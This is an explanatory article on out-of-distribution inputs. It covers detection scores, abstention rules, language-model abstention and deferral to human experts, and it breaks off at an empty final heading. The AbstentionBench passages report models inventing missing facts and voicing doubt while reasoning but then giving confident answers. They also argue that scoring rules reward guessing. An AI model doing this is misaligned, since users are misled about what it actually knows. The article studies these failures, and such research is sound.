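# Responding to out-of-distribution inputs: abstention, deferral and conservative action

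## The problem, and how a system can notice unfamiliar input

Machine learning systems learn from examples. To build an image classifier, engineers collect thousands of labelled photographs and adjust the system until its answers match the labels. This works as long as later inputs resemble the examples, but often they don't. A hospital might buy a new scanner, or a speech recogniser might receive speech in an accent missing from its training recordings. Researchers call a difference between the training data and the data a system receives in use *distribution shift*. An individual input unlike anything in the training data is *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. Mistakes on such inputs are expected, but they are dangerous because the system can present them with the same confidence as correct answers, giving the people who rely on it no warning.

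A system that could notice unfamiliar input would have better options than guessing. It could decline to answer (abstention), pass the decision to a particular person or system (deferral), or act to limit the worst outcome (conservative action), as a driverless taxi does when it pulls over.

### The problem as posed in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five research problems about accidents in machine learning, the last of which is distribution shift. In the paper's set-up, engineers train a model on one distribution of data, p₀, and then use it on another, p∗, which may differ. They have plenty of labelled examples from p₀ and few or none from p∗. The paper's two goals are for the model to often perform well on p∗ and to detect when it is performing badly, so that it can take conservative actions or ask a human.

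The paper's running example is a fictional cleaning robot. It has found harsh cleaning materials useful in a factory, but they could do a lot of harm in an office. The office might also contain pets, which the robot has never encountered and tries to wash with soap. In a real example, some of the authors had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings fail on noisy ones while reporting high confidence in the wrong transcript.

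A system can meet the second requirement even when it fails the first completely. On very unfamiliar data, a model might have no chance of answering correctly and still correctly estimate that its error rate is high. The usual measure is *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Of the answers a calibrated system gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. A speech recogniser that gets half its transcripts wrong in a noisy room, and reports 50% confidence in each, is inaccurate but calibrated. Amodei and colleagues proposed training a speech system on a standard dataset and testing whether it stays calibrated on noisy and accented speech.

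Ten years on, the problem turns up in ordinary products. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial cancer-detection program on 22,673 Swiss screening mammograms from three makes of machine. For cancers found at screening, the program's median suspicion score, out of 100, was 75 on Siemens machines, 74 on GE machines and 28 on Philips machines. With one threshold for all three, the program caught 90.5% of cancers on Siemens and GE and 65.7% on Philips. A separate threshold for Philips raised that to 77.1%, still the lowest of the three. The Philips figures are rough because they rest on only 35 cancers. Blum and colleagues suspect that the program had too little training on Philips images, and they suggest that it may not be usable on some devices. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI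 for breast cancer screening* (March 2026) reports a milder version of the problem in Google's mammography system, whose threshold needed recalibration after a live trial at 12 sites exposed a distribution shift.

### Why not just correct for the shift?

Statisticians have a standard way to estimate how a model will do on new data without new labels. Write x for the input and y for the correct answer. The *covariate shift* assumption holds that the mix of inputs changes while the relation between input and answer stays the same:

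p₀(y|x) = p∗(y|x)

If that is true, the old examples are still correctly labelled and only their proportions are wrong. The fix is to weight each training example by p∗(x)/p₀(x), which is how many times more common such an input is in use than in training. The weighted error on the old data then estimates the error on the new data. Suppose noisy recordings make up 1% of the training set and 50% of the recogniser's input in use. Each noisy recording then counts fifty times, and the estimate depends heavily on a few examples. Amodei and colleagues warn that the variance of the estimate is very large or even infinite unless p₀ and p∗ are close.

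Their more serious objection is that nobody can test the assumption, because it concerns the correct answers under p∗, which are missing. A dark band that indicates fluid in scans from one machine might be an artefact in scans from another. To check, a hospital would need confirmed diagnoses for the second machine's scans, and it could then measure the error directly without the assumption. If the assumption is false, the corrected estimate looks just as credible, so the error can go unnoticed, which is a problem for safety. They also mention alternatives, such as assuming that the frequency of each answer changes while the inputs belonging to it look the same. Such assumptions are typically easier to test, but methods that use them are even more fragile when the model family is wrong.

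Most of the paper's discussion concerns detection. Only two paragraphs, largely a list of gaps, cover what a system should do afterwards. The natural step is to ask a human, but with a complex output it may be unclear what to ask. For example, a doubtful transcript could need help with one word or with the whole recording. In an emergency, there may be no time to ask. For urgent cases, the paper suggests reachability analysis, which optimises performance on the condition that a known conservative policy can always bring the system back to a safe region. Its authors knew of no work that combined such methods with the detection of OOD failures. The paper adds that a system able to act could also gather more information, for instance by moving closer to a speaker it cannot make out. As far as its authors knew, the whole question was "mostly unexplored".

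### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

To detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, a system gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it looks and flags the input if the score passes a threshold.

The oldest score for detecting unfamiliar input in deep learning comes from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). A classifier's last layer produces one raw number per class, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the highest probability as the score and treated a low value as a warning. They did not trust it as a measure of confidence, because exponentials magnify small differences. When they gave random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits, it assigned an average of 91% probability to some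 digit. The score can still be useful because real digits tended to get even higher probabilities, and detection only requires familiar inputs to score higher than unfamiliar ones.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The baseline reached 90% when the familiar images were digits and the unfamiliar ones were noise, and 95% when the familiar images showed ten kinds of object and the unfamiliar ones were photographs of scenes. It reached only 61% when the unfamiliar input was only slightly different, in a test of weblogs against the newswire used to train a part-of-speech tagger.

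A second family of scores measures distance from the training data. The layers before a network's last one reduce an image to a list of features. The Mahalanobis score is the distance from those features to the nearest class average, scaled by how widely the training data spread in each direction.

Whatever the score, the threshold trades one mistake against another. A strict threshold produces false alarms, flags on familiar inputs. A lax one produces misses, unfamiliar inputs that pass. Rarity makes the false alarms worse than they sound. Take 10,000 inputs of which 1% are unfamiliar, and a detector that catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones with a false-alarm rate of 5%:

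| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Of the 590 flags, 95 (16%) are right, so a person who checks them will find a familiar input about five times out of six. For half the flags to be right, either the false-alarm rate must fall below 1% or unfamiliar inputs must be five times as common. AUROC doesn't measure the share of flags that are right, which is partly why Hendrycks and Gimpel reported a second measure.

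The detector in the table is also a good one. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 image models with thresholds that let 95% of familiar inputs through. Scores based on the classifier's outputs, including the 2016 baseline, missed over 60% of unfamiliar inputs on average. At that rate, a detector would flag at most 40 of the table's 100 unfamiliar inputs, and about 7% of all its flags would be correct.

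### Where detection stands

Li and colleagues think the main problem is the features a network learns, rather than the choice of score. They trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The task didn't require any feature that separates dogs from cats, and the network hadn't learned one. Its features for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score achieved an AUROC of 54%. Larger models learn more features, but the improvement with size is slow. Even with the largest model they tried, which was pre-trained on internet-scale image data, any method using the model's features would have an error of over 5% on a hard test.

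The popular remedies have drawbacks. Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on sample outliers lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on altered images it should have been able to classify. Adding a "none of these" class helped only when the training outliers resembled those the network received later.

Benchmarks from the past two years mostly show that a detector's results on one dataset don't carry over to others. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on medical images. On the harder kind of unfamiliar input, where the images resemble the training data, the 2016 baseline averaged 53%, close to guessing. This can happen when a classifier is more confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. When one of the study's classifiers, which recognises surgical instruments, labelled something a grasper, it assigned an average probability of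 79% in familiar footage and 94% in footage of robotic instruments from a different operation. Distance scores did better, and the best averaged 96%. But much of that detector's success came from visible differences in the imaging. It did markedly worse when the scanner and institution stayed the same and only the type of cell changed.

*SABRE* (2026), a paper on choosing between detectors, reports a starker reversal. The MCM detector scores 97.7 on natural photographs but 31.2 on tissue images, which is worse than guessing because it rates ordinary tissue as stranger than real outliers. Detectors that model the density of the training data still performed well. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, offer some hope of predicting which detector will work best. Their method shortlists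 detectors for a trained classifier using only measurements of that classifier. On a new network design, the shortlist's average shortfall from the best available detector was 55 to 80% smaller than that of the strongest single detector used throughout. They tested this on small-image datasets, which are very different from hospital data.

Some published numbers are suspect because the familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. In *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), a detector scored an AUROC of 33% on a document benchmark because the supposedly unfamiliar class had leaked into the training data. The detector correctly treated the class as familiar, which lowered its score. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) documents a photograph that appears both in ImageNet, the usual source of familiar images, and in Places, which older benchmarks use for unfamiliar ones.

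Distance scores work on some medical data, so Li and colleagues' conclusion that using ordinary classifiers for OOD detection is fundamentally misconceived seems too strong as practical advice. But operators still need to test a detector on their own model and on the kind of shift they expect, rather than pick one from a leaderboard. Those tests don't show how the detector will handle shifts they don't expect.

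### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect OOD detector would miss some mistakes and flag some correct answers. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that reads three-dimensional scans of the retina and suggests how urgently a patient needs a specialist. On scans from the type of machine used in its training, it made the wrong suggestion for 55 of 997 patients. On 61 scans from a make of machine absent from its training, the error rate was 16.4%, so about 51 suggestions were right. A detector that flagged every scan from the new machine, and no others, would have missed all 55 errors on the familiar machine and flagged those 51 or so correct suggestions on the new one.

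Uncertainty is a third, separate property. Li and colleagues found that classifiers are unusually uncertain about ordinary ImageNet photographs that contain several objects, since more than one label fits. The classifiers were as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no class they had learned, as they were about familiar images. This fits Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's finding that simple probability scores were best at detecting misclassifications, while the best scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs varied with the network and the size of the shift.

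An operator therefore has to decide what a flag is for. If the aim is fewer wrong answers, unfamiliarity is only a proxy for error, and for mild shifts, such as images from another hospital, Li and colleagues would often prefer a model that handles the input well. One reason to flag unfamiliar input anyway is that the model's calibration was checked only on familiar data, so there is no evidence that a stated confidence of 90% is accurate on a strange input.

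### One scan, three responses

De Fauw and colleagues also tried their system on a second new type of machine, whose scans looked very different from the training scans. The error rate rose from 5.5% to 46.6%. The system contains five copies of the network that maps the tissue in a scan, and on these scans the five maps disagreed strongly. That disagreement could serve as a warning sign. After retraining with 152 extra scans from the new machine, the system made 4 errors in 116 cases. But retraining takes time, and until it is done the system still has to respond in some way to patients' scans from the new machine.

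If the system abstains, it makes no suggestion for that scan. Abstention settles nothing about who reads the scan next, or whether anyone does.

If the system defers, it sends the scan to a particular specialist, called the *expert*. Whether it should defer depends on how accurate the system and the expert each are on this input. Five retina specialists who also had the patients' notes and eye photographs had error rates between 1.7% and 3.4% on the new machine's scans, so deferring is clearly right for those scans. On the familiar machine's scans, the two best specialists working from the scan alone had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8%, compared with the system's 5.5%. Deferring to them on those scans would on average have gained nothing, however unsure the system was about a given patient.

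A system that acts conservatively still makes a suggestion, but chooses the one with the least bad worst case, which here would be an urgent referral. A needless urgent appointment wastes a slot, while a patient whose sight-threatening disease is missed can lose their vision within a short time. The urgent referral is the *fallback*, the action that replaces the normal one. It is safe for a few patients, but if every scan from the new machine triggers it, the clinic fills up and the patients who really are urgent have to wait.

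## Abstention: declining to answer

A system that can abstain combines a predictor f, which produces an answer for every input x, with a gate g, which determines whether the system gives that answer (g(x) = 1) or abstains (g(x) = 0). Researchers call the pair a *selective classifier* and the study of such systems *selective prediction*. The gate usually compares a score with a threshold. The score can measure how unfamiliar the input looks, as an OOD detector's does, but more often it is the predictor's confidence in its answer.

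### When to answer

The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 and abstaining earns 0. If p is the probability that the system's answer is right, answering earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−4) = 5p − 4

points. That beats abstaining only if p is above 0.8, so the system should answer when its confidence exceeds 80%. More generally, if a mistake costs c points, the threshold is c/(1 + c), which is 50% for c = 1 and 99% for c = 99. The rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition, in papers of 1957 and 1970.

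When a system abstains, somebody usually has to deal with the case. Deducting half a point for each abstention to reflect this lowers the threshold in the example to 70%. A clinic with few spare specialists would therefore want its system to answer more often than a clinic with many would, even though the system would make more mistakes.

The rule also assumes that the system is calibrated. If answers given with 85% confidence are right only 60% of the time, each one loses a point on average, but a system following the rule will still give them all.

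### Risk and coverage

A system that always abstains is never wrong, so a low error rate proves little by itself. Researchers therefore report two numbers. *Coverage* is the share of inputs that the system answers, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those inputs:

coverage = P(g(x) = 1)

selective risk = P(f(x) ≠ y | g(x) = 1)

A system that answers 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 40 of those answers wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 5%. A system that always abstains has a coverage of 0, and its selective risk is undefined because it gives no answers. Raising the confidence threshold for answering lowers coverage and usually lowers risk too. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold makes it possible to compare two systems at the same coverage.

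Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with a perfect gate, which lets through every right answer before any wrong one. If the predictor is right on 90% of inputs, a perfect gate lets through no wrong answers up to 90% coverage. At 95% coverage, 5 of every 95 answers are wrong. Real gates fall short because some inputs are ambiguous, the predictor may be too weak for the task, and its confidence scores may rank wrong answers above right ones. Small test sets, imperfect training and distribution shift add to the shortfall.

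Better calibration does little to close the gap. Recalibration mostly corrects the confidence values without changing their order, so 95% might become 80% and 90% might become 70%. At any given coverage, the gate lets through the same answers and makes the same mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot confirmed this on small photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling, a common method that divides a network's raw outputs by a constant, made the networks much better calibrated but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changes the order. A designer needs a good order, so that the gate rejects wrong answers first, and good calibration, so that the 80% threshold falls in the right place.

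### The threshold under distribution shift

Networks might become cautious on unfamiliar inputs without any special detector. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become less familiar, a network's outputs often drift towards a single fixed answer. This is close to the best constant answer, the one that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. They saw the drift on eight datasets of images and text. Their explanation is that an unfamiliar input produces features that match the network's weights poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then comes mainly from the constants the network adds at each layer, which tend to produce the best constant answer.

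To turn the drift into abstention, Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each action, using the rewards from the example above and photographs in ten equally common classes. Guessing a class without looking at the image is right one time in ten, so it earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points on average. Abstaining earns 0, so it is the best action for a network whose predictions have drifted all the way. The network abstained more often as they added noise to the images, and also under shift on three other datasets. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because "abstain" was never the correct label in its training. The comparison is a little unfair because the classifier had no threshold. Its probabilities should drift towards 10% for each class, and Chow's rule would then abstain too.

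The drift only helps when the best constant answer is a cautious one. In a screening programme where 95% of scans are healthy, answering "healthy" without looking earns 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 points on average, so the drift would favour clearing the patient. Some inputs also push the outputs away from the constant answer. Kang and colleagues found this with images deliberately altered to fool a network, and with an age-estimating network whose estimates rose as photographs of faces became more speckled, perhaps because it had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles. The surgical classifier that became more confident when shown robotic instruments is another exception.

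In later tests, Rabanser and Papernot found that abstention methods fell further short of perfect abstention as the distribution shift grew. They used toy data, increasingly corrupted photographs, and tissue slides from a hospital system absent from the training data. Under shift, the predictor becomes less accurate, and its confidence also becomes worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

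Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures with artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur added at five levels of severity. They discarded the least confident 10% of answers and measured how much more accurate the rest were. This gain in accuracy fell to zero as severity rose. For a few models it became slightly negative, meaning the discarded answers were right more often than the ones they kept.

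Part of that fall follows arithmetically from the drop in average accuracy, from 84% on clean images to 34% at the middle level of cloud. Discarding 10% of the answers, all of them wrong, would raise accuracy from 84% to 93% on clean images but only from 34% to 38% on the cloudy ones. Discarding a fixed 10% is the wrong policy when most answers are wrong. A fixed confidence threshold could in principle do better by abstaining on most of the images, but the models were too overconfident for that. At the middle level of cloud, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 40 percentage points for the models pre-trained on satellite and aerial images, and temperature scaling fitted on clean images didn't reduce it. The corruptions were synthetic, and real cloud may be less damaging.

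Chow's rule is still correct under distribution shift, but it needs a reliable probability, which the model may no longer provide. Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing abstention on the model's internal features instead, as distance scores do. A more radical option is to look at the new inputs before choosing the abstention rule.

### Guarantees under any shift

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, took that option and proved a guarantee that holds however much the inputs change. They call the set-up *PQ learning*, after the training distribution P and the distribution in use Q. The learning algorithm receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and it outputs a predictor and a gate. With enough data, two quantities are very likely to be small:

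- the share of inputs from P on which the system abstains
- the share of inputs from Q that the system answers wrongly

The guarantee cannot set a fixed limit on abstentions under Q, because abstaining on every input may be the only safe response if Q looks nothing like P. The guarantee also measures mistakes as a share of all inputs from Q, including those on which the system abstains. A system that answers 2% of the inputs and gets half of those wrong therefore has an error of only 1%, although its selective risk is 50%.

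The unlabelled inputs are necessary because almost any predictor makes some mistakes on inputs that look ordinary. A spammer who finds one message that the predictor misclassifies can send thousands of near-identical copies. Each copy looks familiar, so an abstention rule chosen in advance accepts them all. Only their unusual number reveals the attack. The same can happen without an attacker, for instance when a new disease produces many similar lung scans that could each pass for normal.

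The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a predictor on the labelled examples.
2. Search for a rival classifier that agrees with the predictor on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no rival disagrees with the predictor on more than a small share ε of the new inputs that the system would still answer wrongly or rightly, counted against the whole sample.

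The proof relies on the true labelling rule being a possible rival, since it agrees with every training label. If the predictor still gave wrong answers on more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, the true rule would disagree with all of those answers, and the search would have continued. Abstentions on familiar inputs stay rare because every rival must agree with the predictor on the training examples.

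This requires the true rule to belong to a known class of limited complexity and to stay the same between training and use. The second condition is the covariate shift assumption again. Unlike reweighting, the method doesn't need P and Q to overlap.

The guarantee also requires a lot of data. For a linear classifier with nine input features, a million labelled examples and a million unlabelled inputs, the theorem limits abstentions on P to about 3.4% and errors on Q to about 6.8%. Modern networks are far more complex than this classifier. Noise also weakens the guarantee. If even the best classifier in the class is wrong on 1% of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that both rates stay below about 3.5%.

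Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. It trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from new ones and abstains on inputs that are clearly new. After training on lower-case letters, it achieved low error with few needless abstentions, both when half the new inputs were capitals and when half were near-copies of a few letters it had misclassified. SelectiveNet, whose gate learns only from the training data, failed on the near-copies. But on the capitals, a natural shift, it did well without using the unlabelled new inputs, with an error rate of 0.81% while abstaining on 46% of the inputs.

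Often a system has to respond to each input as it arrives. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, study a stream in which an adversary can insert any number of strange inputs. Abstaining on those carries no penalty, while abstaining on an ordinary input counts as an error. In their main setting, the system learns the right answer after each round. They prove that when the adversary chooses its inputs in advance, mistakes and needless abstentions can both shrink toward zero as a share of the stream. They also prove that, against any algorithm, some adversary can force either mistakes or needless abstentions to number on the order of √T over T rounds.

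### Agents that stop partway

When an agent makes a series of decisions, one bad action can lead it into situations its training never covered. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to agents that imitate an expert and can stop in the middle of a task. The agent learns from full demonstrations in the training environment, and from recordings in the new environment that show what the expert encountered but not what the expert did. For a driverless car, the recordings might be dashcam videos from a new city, without the steering commands.

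Goel and colleagues' algorithm, SeqRejectron, picks one policy that fits the expert's demonstrations, along with a small set of other policies, called validators, that fit them equally well. The agent follows the first policy as long as every validator would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement. Goel and colleagues prove that the agent rarely stops in the training environment, and that in the new environment it performs nearly as well as the expert until it stops. The number of validators doesn't grow with the length of the task.

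The basic version doesn't count costs after the agent stops, so a car that halts in the middle of a junction could still satisfy the guarantee. A second version also counts the costs after the expert takes over. Both versions need recordings of the expert in the new environment, so neither can be used for a situation that nobody has recorded.

### Language models and unanswerable questions

A language model usually has no separate mechanism for abstaining, so it abstains in its text by writing that it doesn't know, asking for a missing detail or pointing out that the question rests on a mistake. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions leave out a necessary fact, such as one that asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. Others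 have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, are unclear about what the user wants, or concern events after the model's training.

The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. It ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger Llama models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Another language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable.

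Training models to reason step by step made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from, and abstention recall was 24% lower on average. It fell even on mathematics and science questions, where the reasoning models had become more accurate. Giving one of them a longer reasoning budget, up to about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often invented information missing from the question. Sometimes they expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. A system prompt that described when to abstain improved abstention in both kinds of model. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so these figures shouldn't be applied to the models of late 2026.

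Most of these failures have little to do with unfamiliar input. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of the questions by deleting facts needed to solve standard school mathematics problems. The wording and topic remain familiar, so an OOD detector may not flag these questions. Questions about recent events are the closest of the six kinds to distribution shift. Such a question can look exactly as it did in training even though the correct answer has changed, which breaks the assumption behind PQ learning.

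### Scoring that rewards guessing

Chow's rule may help explain why language models guess. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. With no penalty for mistakes, c is 0, and so is the threshold c/(1 + c). Guessing a stranger's birthday gives a model a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, while abstaining gives it none. Adam Kalai, one of the inventors of PQ learning, and three co-authors made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They propose stating a confidence threshold in each test question and setting the penalty for mistakes to match. For a threshold of 80%, the penalty is 4 points, as in the example at the start.

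The AbstentionBench results fit this argument. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the Tülu models, whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Abstention got worse in the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the clear-cut reward caused the decline, but a model may also abstain less because its training questions all have answers. Distinguishing these explanations would require training the same model on the same questions with and without a penalty for mistakes.

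## Deferral: handing the decision to someone else

To defer well, a system must estimate both its own chance of being right on an input and the expert's, whereas abstaining well requires only the first estimate.

### When to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced *learning to defer* in a 2018 paper, *Predict Responsibly*. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best possible rule and a way to train a system to follow it. Write p_model(x) for the chance that the model's answer to input x is right, p_expert(x) for the chance that the expert's answer is right, and c for the cost of asking. The system should defer when

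p_expert(x) − c > p_model(x)

The penalty for asking the expert is on the same scale as the probabilities, so a penalty of 5 percentage points means that asking is as bad as a 5% chance of a mistake.

Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right and the expert 60%. The system should keep the case because the expert is less likely to be right. Now suppose the model has a 90% chance, the expert 97%, and the penalty for asking is 5 points. Deferring is worth 97 − 5 = 92, so the system should defer, even though the model is more confident than in the first case. If the penalty were 8 points, the system should keep the case. If the expert is never wrong, the system should defer whenever the model's confidence is below 1 − c, where c is the penalty for asking, which is a fixed threshold like the one for abstention.

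To learn the rule, the system needs training examples that record both the correct answer and the expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag give the classifier one extra output, for "defer", alongside its outputs for the ordinary classes. The training loss for an example with correct answer y is

−log p_y(x) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log p_defer(x)

The first term pushes up the probability of the correct class. The second pushes up the probability of deferring, but only on examples that the expert got right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the outputs with the lowest average loss reproduce the rule for c = 0. For example, suppose an input's three possible classes have chances of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the expert is right 60% of the time. The best outputs are these four numbers divided by 1.6, which gives about 44%, 12.5% and 6% for the classes and 37.5% for "defer". The first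 class has the highest output, so the system answers.

Training the classifier and the deferral rule together lets a limited model specialise. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's examples, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the classifier can only separate classes with a straight line. Trained alone, the classifier fits neither group because it has to use one line for both. Trained jointly, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well. Joint training isn't always practical, and *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) applies the same deferral rule to an already trained classifier without changing it.

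### When both estimates come from familiar data

The proof assumes that the training examples come from the same distribution as the cases in use, so both estimates can be wrong under distribution shift. De Fauw and colleagues' retinal system did slightly better on scans from its usual machine than specialists who saw only the scan, so a deferral rule learned from those scans would leave most cases to the system. The rule could easily do the same with scans from the new machine, which the system read badly, because nothing in its training data would lead it to treat them differently.

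An OOD detector could correct an estimate of the model's accuracy by warning that the model is unreliable. It provides little information about the expert's accuracy, since the expert may find the unfamiliar input just as hard. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people to judge whether photographs that a model had deferred, taken by automatic cameras in the Serengeti, contained an animal. Without seeing the model's prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model had classified correctly and on 50.5% of those it had got wrong, where guessing would give 50%. A distant or camouflaged animal is hard for anyone to see, so people were least useful on the photographs that the model got wrong.

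These photographs were doubtful rather than unfamiliar. Some experts cope well with unfamiliar input, as the retina specialists did with the new machine's scans. An expert who has information the model lacks, such as a patient's notes, is more likely to be right where the model is wrong. But an operator can only find out how well an expert handles a new kind of input by testing the expert on examples with known correct answers.

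### How people treat the cases they receive

Researchers usually estimate an expert's accuracy from answers the expert gave while working alone, then assume the expert will do equally well on deferred cases. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which could occur in any combination.

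Each clinician handled three cases alone and then six with an AI model. For one group, the model gave a score for every condition, right or wrong. For the other, it withheld its wrong scores, and a few right ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you". On the conditions where the model was wrong or would have deferred, the results were:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
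|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Shown the wrong scores | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Told that the model defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring was better than showing wrong scores. The drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. Clinicians may have read the message as a hint that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The conditions with visible scores may also have come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the two groups also differed in age and training. The unaided cases always came first, so their order could explain some of the change.

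In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, people were more accurate when told that the model had deferred (61.9%) than when told nothing about the deferral (58.4%). The researchers suspect that people took the message as a sign of a hard photograph and concentrated more. Showing the model's prediction made people less accurate, and when they saw a wrong prediction with no mention of deferral, they were right only 41.9% of the time. Each photograph required one yes-or-no answer, whereas the clinicians in the other experiment saw some of the model's scores next to gaps where others were missing. Designers therefore can't assume that a deferral message will have the same effect in both kinds of task.

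Deferral can also send the expert a disproportionate share of rare classes, because models are often least sure about them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up about 3% of the training examples. When the methods deferred 10% of all cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the rarer class.

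Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to sort 150 deferred images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. People recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the galaxies were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. They also recognised a smaller share of the non-smooth galaxies when those were the majority. This is the opposite of airport screening, where people tend to miss rare items. Pesenti and colleagues tentatively suggest that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt a long run of identical answers. After longer runs, a switch to the other answer was more often wrong. Telling people that the mix may be uneven might help, though the researchers didn't test this.

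The rule treats p_expert(x) as a fixed property of the expert and the input, but in practice its value also depends on which other cases the system defers and what information it gives the expert about them.

### Tired experts and long queues

An expert's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues therefore replace p_expert(x) with a probability that depends on time. Their system keeps a running summary of recent cases, including whether the expert's latest checked answer was right, and uses it to decide whether to defer the next case. It defers more cases while the expert is doing well and fewer as the expert tires.

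Mou and colleagues tested the method on small photographs, with simulated experts that followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators. The combined accuracy of model and expert rose from 90.4% to 93.7% for the annotator with the largest gain and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the one with the smallest. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, though the smallest was too uncertain to count as an improvement. The method also improved results on chest X-rays and hate speech, again with simulated experts. For the X-rays, they exaggerated the simulated radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to compare.

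Most of the gain on the photographs came from learning the expert's usual pattern of fatigue during training. Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the pattern, but the system receives it only for cases that it defers, so a system that has nearly stopped deferring can't detect that the expert has recovered. The method also assumes that the task stays the same, so it handles changes in the expert but not unfamiliar inputs.

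Experts can also be too busy, particularly when many systems request help at once, as robotaxis did in San Francisco. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) takes the queue for experts into account. Each deferred case makes later cases wait, so the confidence below which the system should defer depends on how many cases are already waiting. When the queue is full, the system has to answer everything itself. The analysis assumes that the experts are always right.

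### Agents that ask while acting

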